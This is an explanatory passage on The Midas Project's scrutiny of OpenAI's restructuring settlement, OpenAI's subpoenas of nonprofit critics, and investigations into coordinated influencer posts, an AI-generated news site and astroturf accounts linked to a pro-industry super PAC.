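The open letter of 4 August was a joint effort by The Midas Project, Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations. According to Encode's press release, more than 100 experts, public figures and organisations signed at the launch, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart, the actor Stephen Fry and nine former OpenAI team members. The Midas Project later put the total at more than 10,000.

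The letter was more focused than the 2024 petition. It called for "at least a basic level of transparency", as quoted by Futurism, and asked OpenAI seven questions it could have answered by publishing documents. The October settlement answered most of them. The answers below are based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Subject of the question | Position after the settlement |
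|---|---|
| Legal duty to put the mission first | Applies to safety and security decisions only |
| Power of the nonprofit | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions, but no longer manages the business |
| Directors' financial conflicts | Partly answered: most directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts |
| Caps on investors' profits | Removed |
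| Commercialising AGI | Permitted; the nonprofit loses its special right to govern AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | The company adopts it as its principles, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
| Operating agreement between nonprofit and business | Apparently not published; details of the profit caps were still secret in November |

The answer on the charter matters because the charter makes the unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed the company's renewed adoption of the charter but argued that the promise would not be legally binding unless it was in the certificate of incorporation.

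### The October settlement

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that set the conditions for not objecting, and Delaware issued a matching statement. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its leaders must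 meet the attorneys general regularly.

The Files had called for OpenAI to keep the profit caps, preserve the primacy of the mission and strengthen oversight. The campaigners lost completely on the caps. They won priority for the mission in decisions about safety and security, but not in other decisions where it might conflict with profit, such as lobbying. They also won considerable oversight on paper, including new duties to report to the attorneys general.

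Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit would still control the company. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, but other shareholders can also remove some of them by a two-thirds vote. At the time of the settlement, all but one of the nonprofit's own directors also sat on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that observers have compared the arrangement with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls large pharmaceutical companies, but that foundation has a fully independent board.

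OpenAI argues that the new structure strengthens the charity by making it rich. Reports from 2023 put the nonprofit's equity at about 2%. OpenAI says the new stake and the warrant will likely make the nonprofit the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success. OpenAI also announced a $25 billion commitment to work on curing diseases and making society resilient to AI.

Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If profits never reach the old caps, 26% is better than 2%. If AI replaces most human labour, the caps could have sent far more money to the nonprofit than its new stake will. The warrant's size is undisclosed, so it is impossible to say how much of that difference it covers. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards fast growth, which could make the nonprofit less willing to delay a risky model.

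The safety committee has used its powers at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review published that September, found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Two directors who had joined both boards in July ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers, the same kind of conflict that the IRS complaint had alleged. By then the nonprofit's stake was worth almost $200 billion. It planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, or about 0.5% of the stake, while a private foundation would have to spend 5%.

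### How much credit the group can claim

Others had started work on OpenAI's structure before the Files. The consumer group Public Citizen complained to California's attorney general in January 2024, when The Midas Project barely existed (Mackie, 2024). Jennings spent more than a year on her review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so she began well before June 2025. In the spring of 2025, a coalition of California nonprofits sent Bonta a petition, hosted by the San Francisco Foundation, that accused OpenAI of violating its charitable trust and its tax exemption.

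OpenAI's biggest retreat, the decision to leave the nonprofit in control, came on 5 May, six weeks before the Files appeared, so the Files can't have caused it. The Midas Project's 2025 campaign more plausibly influenced the conditions that the attorneys general added between June and October, such as the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. But the group was one of several asking for similar things, and neither attorney general has publicly credited the Files or the letter with a particular condition. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, makes a stronger claim for that coalition's influence.

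The critics also wanted different outcomes, and some got less of what they wanted than The Midas Project did. Public Citizen asked for OpenAI's payment to go to a new, independent charity if the restructuring went ahead, because it believed the business already ran the nonprofit. The attorneys general left the money with the existing nonprofit. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement was full of holes.

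## OpenAI's subpoena and the investigations of political campaigns, 2025 to 2026

On 19 August 2025, fifteen days after the open letter, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding The Midas Project's records (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The group was not a party to any lawsuit with OpenAI, and Johnston was still its only employee.

### How the lawsuit reached OpenAI's critics

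Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of a campaign to damage it. In American federal courts, lawyers for either side in a case like this can subpoena evidence from outsiders without first asking a judge. The material has to be relevant and the burden proportionate, but the recipient usually has to raise any objection, and in practice a small organisation needs a lawyer to do so. If the recipient objects, the side that wants the documents must ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

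OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. It had some reason to suspect that he looked for allies in private, since a court filing showed that he had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about a $97 billion bid for OpenAI (Rogelberg, 2025). According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, the subpoenas asked for donor information and for all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg. Musk's approach to Zuckerberg explains why the subpoenas included him and Meta.

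OpenAI's demands to The Midas Project went well beyond Musk and Meta. The Decoder reported that the company wanted all of the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Johnston later told the media outlet A More Perfect Union that OpenAI had asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. He said it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address.

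NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed after they criticised it. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. According to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025), the recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, which had hosted the Californian petition against the restructuring, and Encode, which received two subpoenas, one of them addressed personally to its lawyer, Nathan Calvin. In an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says that a sheriff's deputy came to the door at dinner time and that OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, which Encode had worked on.

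### Coordination or intimidation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to learn about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff to serve papers was standard procedure.

Kwon also wrote on X that The Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, and that this raised "transparency questions". Futurism quotes Johnston's reply that the group had existed for 19 months, had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and would have said so "if you asked a single time".

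Kwon was roughly right about the timing, since nineteen months before October 2025 was March 2024 and Musk first sued at the end of February 2024. But the timing is weak evidence that the group was a front for Musk. A front for Musk would be unlikely to choose Cognition as its first target, or to spend part of 2025 publicising xAI's missed safety deadline. Johnston also pointed out that the group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Kwon's point about transparency was partly fair, because the group's website had named no funders when a reader complained about it in 2024, but OpenAI could have asked by email.

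OpenAI could have looked for Musk's influence by asking about his money and any contact with him. It is hard to see why the company also needed everything the group had said to journalists and congressional offices. The demand for Calvin's messages about SB 53 is even harder to connect to a dispute over OpenAI's charitable mission. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards, but that doesn't explain why the company needed the messages.

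The complaint that the subpoenas were too broad is therefore well supported. Calvin and other recipients accused OpenAI of intimidation, which is a claim about its motive, and the breadth of the demands is only indirect evidence of that. In the same week, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made insinuations about safety groups similar to OpenAI's, according to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

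Older case law gave the nonprofits some protection. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the First Amendment can let a campaign withhold its internal messages from the other side in a lawsuit. The ruling offers less protection for messages sent to reporters and lawmakers, because those messages have already left the organisation.

Some OpenAI employees objected in public. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so. The most concrete damage to The Midas Project, which needs insurance because it makes accusations against large companies, came from the publicity. Johnston said weeks later that insurance brokers had refused to cover the nonprofit after reading about its part in the lawsuit. His is the only account of those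 refusals.

### Influencers against a chip bill

The Midas Project's newsletter, Model Republic, began publishing investigations of hidden backers on the industry's side in January 2026, after OpenAI had looked for hidden backers behind its critics.

The first concerned the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to America's adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. On 15 January, the day after President Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared posts by twelve accounts, four of which had more than a million followers.

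Some of the similarities mean little, such as eight accounts talking about winning or losing the AI race, which politicians of both parties do all the time. Others are harder to explain. Two accounts used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners", and three predicted that the bill would empower Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. Two typed "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, which is hard to do by mistake without copying. Several accounts blamed the bill on Democrats, although a Republican introduced it and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.

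Taken with the other overlaps, the typo makes shared talking points likely. It doesn't prove that both accounts worked from a common script, because the second post appeared three hours after the first and its author could have copied from it. The evidence of payment is weaker. Model Republic suspected Influenceable, a firm that had reportedly paid influencers $1,000 or more per post to oppose limits on buying soda with food aid. Several of the twelve accounts had promoted films that Influenceable marketed, including *Sound of Freedom*, but that film was a hit with conservatives and many unpaid accounts promoted it too. Model Republic acknowledged that it didn't know whether Influenceable, or any organisation, had run the campaign.

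Model Republic named Nvidia as the most obvious beneficiary, since it stood to lose billions in sales and its chief executive had publicly opposed the bill, but had no evidence that Nvidia paid anyone. Model Republic contacted Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine influencers it could reach on a Friday night and published on the Saturday. None of them responded, but they had so little time that their silence is not evidence either way. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* went beyond the evidence in saying that Washington lobbying firms appeared to have organised the posts.

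A month later, Johnston described a similar burst of posts in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*. Five accounts published seven attacks on a Florida bill to regulate large data centres, the last on the night before a committee hearing. All seven warned of higher taxes or costs, and three tagged both the speaker of the Florida House and the White House. The committee still passed the bill 24 to 1.

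The follow-up also reported that Gentry Gevers, one of the participants in the January posts, had been a recruiter for Influenceable. This was the best evidence yet about those posts, but Johnston wrote that it was "not a smoking gun", because the same influencers may work for several firms or join in without pay. Coordination is likely in both cases, payment is plausible, and the client, if there was one, is unknown.

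### The news site without reporters

The next investigations led to Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It launched in August 2025, the same month as the subpoenas. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the launch as part of a campaign against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave the super PAC $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. Leading the Future also has an advocacy arm, Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

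In April 2026 Calvin forwarded Johnston an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, who wanted a comment for a news site, The Wire by Acutus. The questions were loaded, and Chen offered only a written interview. Johnston could find no trace of him online. Chen had also contacted PauseAI in February about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

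In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reported that Acutus had published 94 articles since December 2025 without naming an author or editor. He ran all of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written.

Johnston had evidence that didn't depend on AI-text detectors, which make mistakes. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser included parts of its private editing system, with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and fields for an "AI interviewer". A public data feed contained each article's production history. For half of the articles, the entire AI-led review took 44 seconds or less from the first correction to the last. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the operators published them anyway.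 At least one real person, a Harvard Business School professor, had given the site an interview, believing he was helping independent journalists.

Acutus's own records are strong evidence that software wrote nearly everything on the site and that Chen was a bot. Others could check these records while the files remained online.

The evidence on who ran the site is weaker. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as a source, and its articles favoured several of his firm's clients, including the drug industry's trade group. Another Novus client was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston had no contract or payment record showing that money had passed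 from Leading the Future to Acutus through these firms. He prefaced his conclusion with "if I'm right", but in his headline he called Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" and said that it appeared to be funding the site.

Leading the Future replied on X that it had not known about Acutus before the article, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The reply, quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, confirmed that one of the super PAC's contractors had used the site, which Johnston had not been able to prove. It did not confirm that Leading the Future had paid for Acutus or ordered any article. About 15% of Acutus's articles concerned AI, and the rest covered subjects such as pharmacies, cryptocurrency and Senate races. Acutus therefore looks more like a public relations firm's tool for many clients than a site built for one super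 PAC.

Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun", the same phrase Johnston had used in February. PauseAI was less cautious, writing that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Nobody has shown that OpenAI owned, funded or directed the site, or that the site ran on OpenAI's models, as Johnston speculated. If it did, its operators probably broke OpenAI's ban on using its products for political campaigning. In August the site was still online but had published nothing since it was exposed, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

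### The anonymous accounts

Johnston had a personal stake in the third subject. In April, he wrote that an anonymous X account had been attacking him with AI-generated posts, and he blamed the same political network. He then worked with Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. Lorenz had come across Build American AI when a marketing agency offered to pay her to promote the group's message about the dangers of Chinese AI. Agencies offered other influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video.

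Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as an extreme example of them. The "John Doomer" account claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and boasted of posting dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling systems of their data centres. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, it published a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People linked to the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attack.

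In early June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the accounts, as Transformer reported in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. This investigation is the best confirmed of the three because the organisation it accused conceded the central finding. The admission did not establish who had chosen the content or whether anyone at Build American AI had approved it.

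The Tech Oversight Project, which had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, went further in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, treating the posts as calls for violence that the super PAC had paid for. The rifle post was menacing, but it didn't tell anyone to attack a person, and paying a vendor is not the same as ordering that post. The same article reported that the accounts had used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It also reported that Jason Kwon of OpenAI had amplified the network, and that almost everyone else who did so was affiliated with Leading the Future. If Kwon shared the posts, that shows he liked them, but he may not have known who was writing them.

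### How far OpenAI stands from Leading the Future

On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed the super PAC nor had any insight into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it wrote. It also said that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Days later, Build American AI made its admission about the accounts.

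Transformer found reasons to doubt that the separation was complete. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on the creation of Leading the Future. People in AI policy believed that he had also picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, and neither organisation denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said that Lehane had been consulted at the start and was no longer involved.

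The evidence in Transformer that was most awkward for OpenAI came from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. He wrote in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future, which in turn funded his group.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made every decision. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Both statements could be true even if Brockman's money had reached Leamer's group through the super PAC. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, its president, which would be consistent with everyone's account. Outsiders can't check, because Build American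 AI does not disclose its donors.

The groups' policy positions also suggest a link to OpenAI. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, a strong Illinois safety bill, soon after OpenAI did. Leading the Future came around to New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored it. A group backed by Andreessen's firm opposed both measures, so on these two the super PAC and its advocacy arm were closer to OpenAI than to their other main source of money. They may have been following OpenAI, or responding to the same polls.

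The legal distinction seems to have mattered little in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. OpenAI's claim to have no connection to the operation is hard to accept, because its president paid for much of it and its chief lobbyist helped set it up. But none of this shows that the company directed Acutus or the anonymous accounts.

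OpenAI employees also objected to the super PAC. Some had pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, and by July several had given more than $200,000 in total to a rival one. In a Slack message in June, Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the Brockmans had promised $50 million and paid half of it. Brockman's withdrawal of support became public at the end of September, and Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributed it to pressure from staff.

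By then, Leading the Future had helped defeat Bores in a congressional primary in New York. The industry did worse in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that AI super PACs changed tactics in October amid a backlash from both parties. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost in November, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina.
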